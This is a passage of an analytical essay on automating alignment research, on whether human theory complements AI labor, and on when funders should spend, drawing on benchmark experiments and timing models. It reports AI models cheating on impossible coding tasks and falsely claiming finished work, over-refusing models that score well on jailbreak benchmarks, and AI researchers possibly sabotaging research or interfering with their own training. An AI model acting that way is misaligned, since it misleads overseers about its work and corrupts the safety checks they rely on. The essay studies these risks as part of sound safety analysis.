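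How much a wide search helps may depend heavily on the task. *AIM* (2026), which presents a system for managing ideas in automated research, includes an analysis in which a wide search helps most when good directions are rare among many plausible ones. That could describe weak-to-strong supervision, where most published methods had recovered only about a fifth of the gap. For the August failures, the literature already pointed to techniques that work, and the range of methods that agents tried did not correlate with how well they did.

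The literature survey could also have served the same purpose as April's suggestions, because an agent that has just read about many kinds of method doesn't need a person to tell it they exist. If so, the August agents still had human direction, but from published papers instead of a briefing.

Opus 4.8 may also be better than Opus 4.6 at choosing what to try. Running both models on the same problem would be an easy way to find out, but neither experiment did this. The August result is statistically stronger because it had 30 runs on each side, but it is about detailed recipes, so it doesn't show that April's vague, low-effort suggestions have stopped being useful.

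### People still built the tests

Another August experiment shows how much the agents depended on good measures. Chen and colleagues had one team optimize a single benchmark for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

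A follow-up experiment applied the same approach to jailbreaks, with three teams that each optimized a different benchmark. Every team improved its own score, but on average the winning methods made almost no difference on the benchmarks their teams hadn't seen. More labor wouldn't have fixed this, because the agents were already good at raising the scores they were given.

Scores can also reward the wrong behavior. A model that refuses every request looks very safe on a jailbreak benchmark. In a week-long run on a larger model, the highest-scoring version scored 48, but it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6. The researchers had expected this problem and added a check for excessive refusals in advance. Without that check, the agents would have delivered the version that scored 48.

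Even with several benchmarks, higher scores eventually seemed to stop indicating safer behavior. In a separate audit for deception, the agents' mid-scoring method did about as well as their top-scoring one. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each of two failures, and the models may have been about as safe as models that small can be. But if the benchmarks were what limited progress, improving them would have helped more than another thousand hours of searching.

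Some of the work behind good benchmarks is conceptual. One of the deception benchmarks counts a statement as a lie only if it contradicts the belief the model states without pressure. This separates lying from being wrong, and someone had to draw that distinction before agents could optimize against it. Chen and colleagues also had to decide which behaviors to group together. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, so they wouldn't use one to test a fix for the other. These decisions are small, but they are much closer to theory than a training recipe is.

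The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, which is more accurate than the title of Anthropic's announcement, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). Chen and colleagues give ARC's diamond problem as one example of work that is too hard to supervise for this approach. People also need to be able to tell that the measures are right, because Bowkis and colleagues expect research on hard-to-check tasks to contain systematic errors that people don't detect.

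Agents can already build tests, but so far they do it better with detailed human help. In October 2026, Li and colleagues at Meta asked agents to create benchmarks for AI research agents. One benchmark was about whether an author's reply resolves a peer reviewer's criticism. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 built three versions of it and attempted each one. It scored 90 on the version built without human input, 84 on the version built from a one-sentence instruction, and 43.5 on the version built from a detailed specification and a set of sources that a person had chosen. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in building them, scored 98, 83 and 66.

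A low score is good here only if the benchmark is hard for the right reasons. Muse Spark also judged whether each benchmark was valid, so the check wasn't very independent. Only one run had no human input, and the agent chose its own subject for that run. The detailed specification also came with better sources, so the human's knowledge may have mattered more than their direction.

Another part of the experiment avoids some of these problems. When an agent stopped making its benchmark harder, Li and colleagues split the run into two copies and gave one of them three pieces of advice on how to build the tasks, keeping everything else the same. Muse Spark scored 64 on the advised copy's benchmark and 88 on the other copy's. This is again a single comparison, but it suggests that people who know what makes a good test can still help agents.

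Agents have struggled with more open-ended research, as in the two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues. Clubic reports that Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, a co-author of one such study, says agents gave up promising leads too early and ignored outside feedback. In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a case study on searching telecom support tickets, people supplied the data, code, evaluation and baselines, but the agents still tended to make small adjustments instead of rethinking the design.

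Agents also make different choices from people. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compared agents' ideas with what human researchers had done in their AI papers. The closest idea for each paper averaged 0.29 for similarity, and ideas overall averaged 0.15. But different ideas aren't necessarily worse. In April, agents succeeded with several approaches that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail.

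### What the agents took from earlier research

Chen and colleagues warn against reading the August result as showing that human ideas are no longer useful to AI researchers. Before each run, four other agents surveyed the literature on the failure and wrote up the methods they found, including how to reproduce them. The runs with and without a human idea both used such a survey, so the experiment measured what one more idea adds to published human knowledge.

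The automated alignment researchers (AARs) relied heavily on existing human research. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique published in 2023. For power seeking, 95% taught the model to prefer better answers over worse ones, another established approach. For deception, the human and AAR proposals shared the same core and cited the same earlier paper for it.

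The agents could also come up with less obvious methods when they had to. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that an AI judge rated novel enough. In an independent audit, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the usual one, but the new method for sycophancy was worse.

To estimate how much the literature helped, Chen and colleagues also ran agents on sycophancy without internet access. Agents with a survey closed 29.4% of the gap, and agents without one closed 20.7%. This is the closest either experiment comes to measuring the value of earlier human work, but there was only one run of each kind, and when the researchers repeated a setup, its results varied by more than this 8.7-point difference. Agents with both a survey and the internet closed only 23.3%. There is no obvious reason more information would make them worse, so chance probably had a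 large effect.

The survey also consisted mostly of training methods and experimental findings, so even if it was worth nine points, that would show the value of earlier empirical research. Neither experiment is evidence for or against agents needing theory, because every agent had a well-framed problem and neither experiment varied how much theory the agents had.

### An experiment on theory

The missing experiment would test agents on the same problem with and without a body of theory. The theory would have to be new, because current models have already been trained on most of what theorists have published. A group such as ARC could keep a set of definitions and partial results private until the experiment was over. ARC's estimation problem would be a good first test because attempts at it can be scored clearly.

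Three groups of agents would work on the problem:

- One group gets the problem, some starter code and a survey of published work.
- Another gets all of that and the new theory.
- The last group gets what the first group has, plus extra computing and an instruction to develop its own theory before it starts.

The last group matters because theory can be useful and still be a poor purchase, if agents can cheaply write their own.

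Each group should also work with different amounts of AI labor, such as 24 and 240 agent-hours. Suppose the theory raises the score by 10 points at 24 agent-hours. If it raises the score by 20 points at 240, theory and AI labor are complements over that range, and if it raises it by only 2, they are substitutes. The problem has to be far from solved, because agents that have already reached a PGR of 0.97 have almost no room to improve. Theory would then look like a substitute however useful it was.

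Ten runs for each combination would take 7,920 agent-hours, or about $174,000 at April's rate of $22 an hour. Ten may not be enough to detect a small effect, given how much the August results varied between runs. But the runs would cost about a thousandth of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, and they would provide direct evidence on whether that kind of work complements AI labor.

The estimation problem would mostly test partial results, because the question is already precise. To test definitions, the agents would have to start from a vague concern, as in Li and colleagues' work on benchmarks. Researchers could ask the agents to build a test for deception and give only half of them a new theoretical definition of deception. The researchers would train some models to deceive people in known ways, mix them with honest models, and count how many models each test identifies correctly.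 Some of the deceptive models should behave in ways the theorists hadn't considered. Otherwise, a high score might show only that the agents had followed the definition they were given.

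## Does theory help people check what AI researchers produce?

The automated researchers in Anthropic's experiments had scores that showed whether a method worked. A developer deciding whether the next model is safe to release may have thousands of results but no score for safety. Someone has to decide which results to believe and what conclusion they support together.

Once AI research is abundant, this checking may be the scarce input. Suppose a team can check 200 studies a month, and a new definition of deception would halve the time each check takes. If AI agents write 150 studies a month, the team can already check them all without the definition. If they write 1,000, the definition lets the team check 400 instead of 200. A definition like this complements AI labor as long as people have to do the checking and can't keep up.

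Irving told 80,000 Hours that people can usually judge and correct a model's work while models are below human intelligence. Once models pass that level, he expects them to increasingly determine the feedback used to train their successors.

### A convincing but wrong safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could produce a convincing safety assessment that wrongly shows low risk, and that the developer would then confidently release a misaligned model. Their argument assumes only that the assessment depends on hard-to-check tasks, though sabotage by the AI researchers would be a further reason for doubt. Bowkis and colleagues think two of these tasks are especially important.

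One part of checking is judging what a proxy shows, since researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. Suppose they train a small model to deceive people, then find a method that removes the deception. Even if the experiment is flawless, someone still has to decide how far the result applies to a large model that learned to deceive without anyone intending it.

The other is combining evidence. An assessment will probably draw on many studies, each uncertain. If the studies share methods or assumptions, they can all be wrong for the same reason. The assessment could then be badly overconfident even if each study's stated uncertainty is correct.

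Scientists often make both kinds of mistake, and later work usually corrects them. In alignment, people might not discover a mistake until a released model misbehaves, which may be too late.

### Five studies that share an assumption

Suppose five studies each conclude that a model isn't scheming. Each has a 10% chance of a flaw that would make it reach this conclusion even if the model were scheming. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all five studies have one is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If the only possible flaw is an assumption that all five share, the chance is 10%.

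Someone who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that the model was scheming would end up at about 1 in 100,000 in the independent case and 1 in 11 in the shared case, even though the five papers could look exactly the same in both.

Most real cases will be somewhere in between. The middle row of this table assumes a 1% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, plus enough independent risk to bring each study's total to 10%.

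| Chance that the shared assumption is wrong | All flawed: 1 study | 5 studies | 10 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.001% | 0.00000001% |
| 1% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even a 1% chance of a shared flaw makes five studies a thousand times as likely to mislead as five independent ones, and adding five more barely reduces that risk.

In the middle row, proving the shared assumption would reduce the chance of being misled by 0.9 percentage points with one study and by 1 point with five. More AI labor therefore hardly changes the value of the proof, but it greatly reduces the value of another study. A sixth study on the same assumption would lower the risk by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Resolution's founders claim that a proof is worth a thousand experiments, which could be true here as long as the proof doesn't rest on the same assumption as the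 experiments.

Shared assumptions can be hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how a model's persona drives its behavior. Agents may also share errors because they have the same weights and training data, and human reviewers share biases too. Checking the papers two at a time isn't enough to show that they are independent. For example, if two people each flip a coin and a third records whether the coins match, any two of the three results are independent of each other, but knowing both tells you the third.

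The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every study result that depends on models being unable to do this stops holding at once.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse in AI research, mainly because training models on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Suppose a human-written paper contains ten errors and reviewers catch eight. An AI-written paper might contain only three, all of a kind that reviewers miss. The AI-written paper has fewer errors before review, but afterward it still has three, while the human-written paper has two.

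AI agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", and the model would then know it was being tested for scheming. Models can pick up subtler clues about who wrote a text, so an agent could reveal a test in places a reviewer would never check.

Checking AI research gets harder as the number of papers grows, because reviewers are likely to rush. Eventually, the arguments may depend on concepts that people can't follow. Once agents invent their own measures of alignment, a hidden flaw in one measure will affect all the later research that uses it.

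Some evidence shows that recent models misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But they acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, and they haven't measured how many errors survive review in AI research compared with human research. Newer models have also replaced both of the models tested. AI research is easier to review in some ways, because a reviewer can read an agent's full record of its work or have other agents repeat the experiment.

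### Turning part of a judgment into a test

Theory can help by replacing part of a vague judgment with a claim that people know how to test. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The company wants to know that the agent won't sabotage the research, for instance by producing false results. In their sketch, the company trains the agent through debate and then has to defend four claims:

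- Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium.
- Near that equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Further training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
- An error rate of ε can't lead to an unacceptable outcome.

These claims are easier to work on than "the agent won't sabotage research". A theorist can try to use the rules of the debate to prove the limit on mistakes. The equilibrium claim could fail if a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. One proposed test freezes one debater and keeps training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward doesn't fall much, that is evidence that it wasn't holding back. AI agents could run this test without an agreed definition of scheming.

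The last claim also has a mathematical version, which comes from Christiano. Let $\rho$ be the most that one bad decision can cost and $k$ the delay before the next round of training. The situation is low-stakes if $\rho k$ is small compared with the total value at stake. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over $T$ decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows no faster than

$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

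up to a constant. If $\rho = 2$ and $k = 10$, and the constant is 1, the loss is at most 2,000 over 10,000 decisions, or 0.2 per decision. Over a million decisions, it is at most 0.02 per decision.

The formula doesn't help if a single decision could be catastrophic, because $\rho$ is then enormous. Buhl and colleagues try to keep the stakes low by putting the research agent in an offline data center that the company resets after each job. This limits what the agent can do directly, but if the company acts on a safety assessment the agent wrote, one error could do serious harm. People still have to judge how large $\rho$ is, so the theory reduces the part that is hard to check but doesn't eliminate it.

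The theorems about debate also have limits. With unlimited computing power, two debaters playing perfectly can lead a judge with limited computing power to the right answer on a very large class of questions. Real debaters have limited computing power, so a long argument with a hidden error can defeat them. The sketch uses a newer protocol that Buhl and colleagues believe avoids this problem. One debater breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other assigns each a probability. The protocol gives an answer only if small changes in those probabilities wouldn't change the answer much.

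A developer would at least know what to check before relying on such a debate, though nobody knows how often real research questions meet the condition. Buhl and colleagues don't think their sketch can support a strong safety argument yet, partly because nobody can reliably show that a model isn't holding back in training.

### What a proof checker can't confirm

People can leave proofs to AI more safely than any other part of theory. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) explains that a language model doesn't need to be trustworthy if a separate program checks its proofs. A wrong proof wastes time, but a working checker will reject it. People still have to check the theorem's statement and definitions themselves, as with the natural latents theorem.

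Suppose a theorist defines an honest system as one that never asserts anything it believes to be false. An AI agent designs a system to guard the diamond and writes a proof, which Lean accepts, that the system is honest in this sense. The owner then asks whether the diamond is safe. The system has inferred that a thief took it, but answers that the camera shows the diamond in its usual place. That answer is true, so it is consistent with the proof, but the definition didn't capture what the owner cares about.

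*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) lists four conditions that must hold for an accepted proof to guarantee that a deployed system is safe, starting with a sound proof checker. Mathematicians don't re-examine their checkers, axioms and definitions for every theorem, because they already share confidence in them. Alignment theorists don't yet have definitions that people trust in this way.

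Some questions about AI software have clear specifications. Donaldson and his collaborators are using AI to build provably correct software for running language models. The software has to compute a precise function of the model's weights and the text so far. A proof could show that it does this, but the proof would hold even if the model deceived its users.

Because a checker can't confirm that a specification is right, Donaldson recommends reviewing and testing it carefully, including with randomly generated cases. AI agents could help test alignment definitions in a similar way, by generating thousands of situations in which a system satisfies the definition. People could then look for any in which the system is plainly dishonest, as in the answer about the camera. It's much easier to recognize a failure like this than to write a definition that avoids it. But as the computer scientist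 Edsger Dijkstra said of software, testing can't show that there are no errors.

### Automating the checkable research first

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed first automating the research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. AI systems would do a great deal of this research, which would help people automate what he calls "conceptual research", the work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it.

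Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how people can check it, not on how much insight it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, because it made predictions that people could test. In alignment theory, most definitions are conceptual research, but proofs aren't. Under Carlsmith's plan, AI would therefore take over proofs early and definitions late.

The plan depends on using experiments to find out which ways of checking AI work are reliable. Carlsmith suggests several that automated researchers could run:

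- Keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them.
- Put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see which methods help people find them.
- Train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check, as evidence about how it will do on problems they can't.

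Agents could also study models' internals for signs that a model is trying to mislead people. If enough of this works, people will have methods for judging AI's conceptual research that have already been tested, and can then have AI write the definitions too. A definition that a theorist writes today would then save only the effort of having AI write one.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI system as good at alignment research as top human experts without first making major conceptual advances that they can't test. Similarly, he thinks people could automate physics research without first making much progress in physics. If he is right, early theory is less necessary than it looks. He still thinks conceptual work can help people choose experiments and strengthen safety cases, and he assumes that safe superintelligence will require much more of it, though AI could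 do a lot of that later work.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that research divides neatly into checkable and uncheckable kinds, because even running experiments involves fuzzy judgments. They also doubt that good performance on checkable tasks will reliably carry over to uncheckable ones. For example, a developer might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the model may learn their flaws and repeat them in the new tests, and people who can't judge the new tests won't notice.

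They see two possible solutions, and theory could contribute to both. One is to understand generalization well enough to predict when a model's skill will carry over. The other is to develop a better method to help people supervise work they can't judge unaided. Existing methods such as debate mostly break a claim into steps and combine them by deduction, so they don't handle the correlated probabilities in a safety assessment. Carlsmith's plan may therefore need new theory just when it moves from research people can check to research they can't.

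But many of the experiments that Bowkis and colleagues propose are close to Carlsmith's. For example, they want to test whether non-experts with AI help can judge work that experts understand, and to use finished research too recent to be in a model's training data. AI agents could do much of this. The main disagreement is about how far success on questions with known answers will carry over to questions without them.

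Carlsmith also takes some comfort in companies having to solve similar problems to automate biology and other sciences. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* replies that progress in AI capabilities ultimately shows up in objective measures such as revenue, while alignment depends on fallible human judgment. Alignment may therefore be harder to automate, however much effort people put in. This is a good reason to worry about automating alignment research, but a weaker reason to prefer human theory, because people have to use the same fallible judgment to evaluate that theory.

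The judges' own knowledge may matter more. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of typical online crowdworkers could evaluate new string theory research, even if AI systems debated it for them. Donaldson suspects that fewer people will end up with deep expertise if they turn to AI whenever they get stuck. If both are right, the number of people who can judge a new definition of deception could fall just as AI systems start producing hundreds of such definitions. Theorists who work on these definitions now would be better prepared to check the AI versions, even if nobody uses their own. Buhl and colleagues expect a better understanding of alignment to help people evaluate AI-generated solutions.

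### Checking against a mistaken theory

In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light traveled through a substance called the aether. If they had had thousands of AI agents in 1880 and accepted only papers consistent with the aether, the agents would have produced increasingly detailed accounts of a substance that doesn't exist, and reviewers would have rejected anything resembling relativity. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory eventually led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues use the aether to show how a whole field can misjudge the evidence. Alignment researchers may not get a safe experiment that corrects such a mistake.

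A theory that everyone uses to check AI research becomes a shared assumption, like the one behind the five studies. If a definition of deception has a 5% chance of missing something important, this risk remains however many studies use it. Informal judgment isn't necessarily safer, because reviewers share blind spots. The definition is an improvement if those blind spots would mislead reviewers 8% of the time, but relying on it alone makes things worse if the figure is 2%. Nobody has good estimates of the risk from either the definition or the blind spots.

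Using more than one definition would help. If two definitions each have a 5% chance of missing the problem, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.25%. Buhl and colleagues similarly suggest combining their argument with independent evidence from a model's behavior and internals.

A human definition could therefore be worth having even after AI systems can write equally good ones, because people and AI are likely to make different mistakes. But AI systems that start from the human definition may inherit its flaws, and the combined risk could then be close to 5% again. To keep the human and AI definitions independent, a theorist would have to withhold at least some definitions from the agents and use them only to check the finished work, so those definitions couldn't also save the agents time.

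## Can theory wait until AI labor is cheap?

A definition that makes AI labor more productive may still be the wrong thing to fund this year. If the woman with the garden also had a free weekend in February, she could map the water pipes then, and the map would help the spring diggers just as much. A funder might similarly wait until AI labor is nearly ready, or until AI is cheap enough to do the theory too.

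*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes a common version of this reasoning, in which if AI is going to dominate alignment research, people should perhaps work out how to safely get research from future systems instead of doing it slowly themselves. The essay calls this a key motivation for several popular agendas.

### When is an hour of work worth most?

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asks when work against risks such as human extinction is most valuable. He describes five effects, only one of which favors waiting.

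That effect is *nearsightedness*, the difficulty of seeing clearly, far in advance, which risk will matter or what will help against it. Early work may address the wrong problem, duplicate what someone would have done anyway, or require great effort for something that later tools will make easy. AI labor is one such tool, at least for routine proofs. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

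*Course setting* means changing the direction of a larger effort, and it's worth more early because more of the effort is still to come. In alignment theory, a counterexample can do this by showing that a training method can't work, which a developer would much rather know before assigning thousands of agents to improve it.

*Self-improvement* covers lasting gains in ability, such as those from a degree. A theorist who learns this year to tell good definitions from bad ones can apply that skill to every AI-written definition she later reviews. But she gains little if agents soon judge definitions better than she does.

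*Growth* covers work that produces more work later. Ord guessed that an early hour of movement building could produce a hundred hours of later work. A theory group grows this way when it trains new theorists, though the training is less valuable if AI can replace them by the time they finish. Ord also counts investing money as growth, so growth can be as much a reason to save money as to hire theorists.

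*Serial depth* is the number of stages that must be done one after another. No number of builders can start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and some research works the same way. Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others. The business examples he knew spanned a couple of years at most, and he couldn't tell how the benefit of starting early compared with the danger of working on the wrong problem.

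Ord concluded that direct research should mostly come late, except where it helps set the course, build skills or attract people. But he expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. People can predict the next three years much better than the next thirty, so his factor of ten is a poor guide for a funder who expects very capable AI soon.

*Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) gives a median date of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100, which leaves about a 10% chance that such AI arrives within three years. He lists foundational research among the kinds of work that can bring large benefits, but only after a number of years. Over three years, he expects shorter-term options to do more good than most of the work on that list.

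A funder with Ord's uncertainty shouldn't treat 2038 as a deadline. Theory that takes ten years would be useless in some of the futures he considers and very valuable in others. Nearsightedness is also a problem again in his long futures, because AI systems could change a great deal by then. He advises less enthusiasm for approaches tailored to today's world when planning for those futures.

### What would people learn by waiting?

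The case for waiting is stronger if researchers will learn a lot from systems that don't exist yet. Christiano doubts that seeing current alignment methods fail would suggest better ones.

He still thinks that experience is useful, though. In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, he says that he underrated scientific understanding in 2016 and now thinks it should be the large majority of alignment work, with a bit of effort left for fundamentally new methods. His reply to the case for waiting is about those new methods, whereas studying how training shapes a particular model's behavior still requires that model.

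Some theory also stays relevant longer. ARC's estimation problem, for example, would still matter if companies changed how they build AI systems. A definition of a chatbot's persona might not, because it depends on how companies train chatbots.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, assume that the stock of alignment research loses 3% of its value a year, with a plausible range of 1% to 20%. Research done three years early would lose about 9% of its value at the 3% rate and about 45% at the 20% rate. The 3% figure is rough, since it rests on a guess about how much research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful in 2050. It also leaves out the possibility that AI could redo the research for almost nothing. For a funder with a three-year horizon, that possibility is probably a much better reason to wait than the risk that the theory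 will be out of date.

### Scarce attention in a short delay

Christiano's main argument against leaving the thinking until later is that people could probably delay more powerful AI for months or years, not decades, if existing alignment methods stopped working and they wanted time to find another approach. Even with dramatic evidence of severe risk, he considers a delay of four years less likely than not.

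He expects those months or years to be chaotic. Immediate threats would take up much of people's attention, and they would struggle to coordinate. AI might solve a problem in an area nobody had explored, but people would need time to understand the solution before they could trust it and build on it.

Christiano doesn't think more AI labor would fully compensate, because he expects AI systems to have their own difficulty dividing up work over a very short period. A thousand agents can try a thousand approaches to one step at once, but they can't take the next step until one succeeds. He thinks people would find it especially hard to take on ambitious projects they hadn't "already systematized". He thinks extra time would still help a lot, but not enough to make preparation irrelevant.

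Christiano is predicting how people would behave in a crisis, mainly by imagining one in detail. He could be wrong in either direction. A visible failure might bring thousands of capable people into alignment research who could share the reviewing, but it might also bring so many proposals that the few people able to judge them fall further behind. *AI for AI safety*, which discusses strategies that rely on future AI labor, also lists available time and political will as practical concerns.

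### Twelve steps in 26 weeks

When research steps must be done in order, limited human time for review can be a reason to start early. Suppose a result needs 12 steps, each of which depends on the one before. If AI agents take one week on each step and people then take two weeks to review it, the result takes 36 weeks.

If the research window lasts 26 weeks, only eight of the 12 steps get done in that time, so people have to do the other four before the window opens. If review takes no time, all 12 steps take 12 weeks, so early work is unnecessary.

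The table shows how many of the 12 steps fit into 26 weeks at other speeds.

| Human review of each step | AI takes 1 week | AI takes half a week | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 week | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 weeks | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 weeks | 5 | 5 | 6 |

With two weeks of review, fast enough AI removes the need for an early start, but with four weeks, even instantaneous AI leaves six steps undone. If Christiano's prediction about attention is right, review will take longer (moving down the table) just as AI labor gets faster (moving right).

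A chain of lemmas that Lean can check belongs near the top of the table, and a funder can leave it until later. A chain of definitions belongs further down, because people have to judge each definition before anyone builds on it.

Agents could also start the next step without waiting for the review. If one team of people reviews the steps in order, all 12 take 25 weeks, which just fits the time available. But each failed review adds three weeks, because two weeks of reviewing are wasted and the agents need a week to redo the step. If each step has a 90% chance of passing, the chance that all 12 pass is only 28%, so finishing a few steps in advance would still be a sensible precaution.

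The four steps that people do early have to be the first four, and in theoretical work these are likely to include the problem statement and the main definitions. This is convenient for theorists, who would be doing the part of the work that AI currently does least.

The example shows only that theorists who need three months for each step have to start a year before the window opens, not that they should start today. A funder who knew it would open in 2030 could wait until 2029 and avoid some nearsightedness. But nobody knows the date, and for proofs like the one about natural latents, the window has arguably opened already. An early start is therefore partly insurance, and it's worth more to a funder who thinks the window could open next year than to one who is confident it won't.

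### Cook and Corlouer's model

In 2022, before AI labor was cheap, Cook and Corlouer built a mathematical model of this kind of decision for donors. In the model, a single funder controls all the charitable money for reducing risks from AI. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest, aiming to maximize the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well when it arrives.

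The model keeps track of stocks of money, research and influence. Write $M$ for money, $r$ for the rate of return, and $x_R$ and $x_I$ for spending on research and influence. Money changes at the rate

$$\dot{M} = rM - x_R - x_I$$

and the stock of research, $R$, changes at the rate

$$\dot{R} = x_R^{\eta}R^{\alpha} + \lambda R$$

Here $\lambda$ is negative, so old research loses value. The parameter $\alpha$ sets whether existing research makes new research cheaper or more expensive, and Cook and Corlouer left it at zero because they were unsure. Influence follows a similar equation, except that it also gets more expensive as other groups compete for it. Research and influence combine into "preparedness" using the same type of formula as the production model for theory and AI labor. The probability of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness grows.

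The most important parameter for the timing question is $\eta$, which is set at 0.3 in the model. At that value, doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more new research. Ignoring interest and lost value, a funder who spreads a fixed sum over ten years gets about five times as much research as one who spends it all in a single year. This is a strong reason not to save everything for the end.

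Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. The 35% rate was for a median AGI date of 2030 and a hard alignment problem. With an equally hard problem and a median date of 2050, the best rate was about 5%. They estimated that donors were spending at most 3%. In most cases, the best spending schedule did 5% to 15% better than a default of spending only the investment returns, and 15% to 50% better than a naive projection of what donors were doing.

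These percentages describe the situation in October 2022. Cook and Corlouer assumed about $4 billion in starting capital, based partly on an estimate of Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which collapsed the following month. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". When he later allowed for uncertainty in nearly all of them, the best fixed rate was 4% to 6% a year.

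A second model in the same work separates building up skills, people and trust from using them. In all its results, use peaks after the most likely year for AGI. A reader of the EA Forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it refuted the model. Cook and Corlouer attributed the result to the community growing faster than the chance of AGI was falling, so waiting remained worthwhile.

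### Last-minute research

The model can also include a "fire alarm", a moment when the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive and can quickly spend some of the remaining money. Cook and Corlouer left it out of their main results. When they included it, they usually assumed six months of warning, during which the funder could spend a tenth of the money.

They expected last-minute research to be very inefficient, partly because the most useful work might have to happen in secure laboratories with few people. They set $\eta$ at 0.05 for this period, so a hundred times as much money would raise the rate of research by only 26%. They also assumed, without data, that doubling the stock of research beforehand would make last-minute research 23% more productive. Early research therefore complements last-minute spending in their model.

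Even so, the alarm was very useful. The overall score rose by 36% with half a year of warning, and by 56% with a full year in which the funder could spend a fifth of the money. Perhaps unexpectedly, having an alarm also made it better to spend faster before it went off.

Neither phase has a separate term for AI labor. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that AI assistants could speed up research, and suggested that a user could allow for this by making research cheaper over time, or by using the fire alarm and setting high returns to research while it lasts. They didn't expect the omission to matter much.

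It could matter a lot in 2026. If AI agents can work in large numbers without getting in each other's way, the last-minute value of $\eta$ might be 0.7 instead of 0.05. Ten times as much money would then produce five times as much research, instead of 12% more, which would make saving for the alarm look far better.

### What happens when research gets cheaper?

A smaller calculation shows how a falling price changes the advice. Suppose a funder has a fixed sum to spend over two years and wants as much research as possible in total. There is no interest, and research from the first year doesn't help with research in the second. If labor becomes $k$ times cheaper in the second year, the best share to spend in the first is

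$$\frac{1}{1+k^{\eta/(1-\eta)}}$$

This gives the following shares for the first year.

| $\eta$ | Same price | Labor 10 times cheaper | Labor 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0.5% | 0.002% |

In the top row, the funder should still spend a quarter of the money before the price of labor falls tenfold, because ten times as much labor only doubles the research. In the bottom row, the funder should save nearly all the money. How far the price falls therefore matters less than whether more labor keeps producing more research.

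Cheap research would be a stronger reason to wait than cheap labor. If the same spending bought ten times as much *research* in the second year, the first-year share would drop to about 4% even with $\eta$ at 0.3. This assumption is closer to the adjustment Cook and Corlouer suggested.

The risk that research will come too late is a reason to spend earlier. Suppose there is a 50% chance that research in the second year comes too late to use. With $\eta$ at 0.3, this risk almost exactly cancels the effect of a tenfold fall in the price of labor, and the funder should again spend about half the money in the first year. With $\eta$ at 0.7, the first-year share rises only from 0.5% to about 4%.

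The calculation adds the two years' research together, which favors waiting. If definitions from the first year made the second year's agents more productive, it would be worth spending more in the first year. The right value of $\eta$ probably also varies between kinds of theory work. A thousand agents can prove separate lemmas in parallel, but if they all look for one good definition, they may duplicate each other's work and then wait for the same reviewers.

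An earlier model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, went further and assumed that money could instantly buy research at any scale. This was unrealistic for human researchers, but it's closer to what people now hope for from AI labor. Peak spending was 3% of capital a year with a median AGI date of 2050, and 5% with a median only ten years away. The rates are this low partly because money left over after AGI arrives also has value in the model.

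In the comments, the model's creator adds that nobody can save labor except by turning it into money and back. If a theorist waits a year, that year of work is lost, and although the funder still has the money, it may not buy an equally good year of work later.

### Saving for the intelligence explosion

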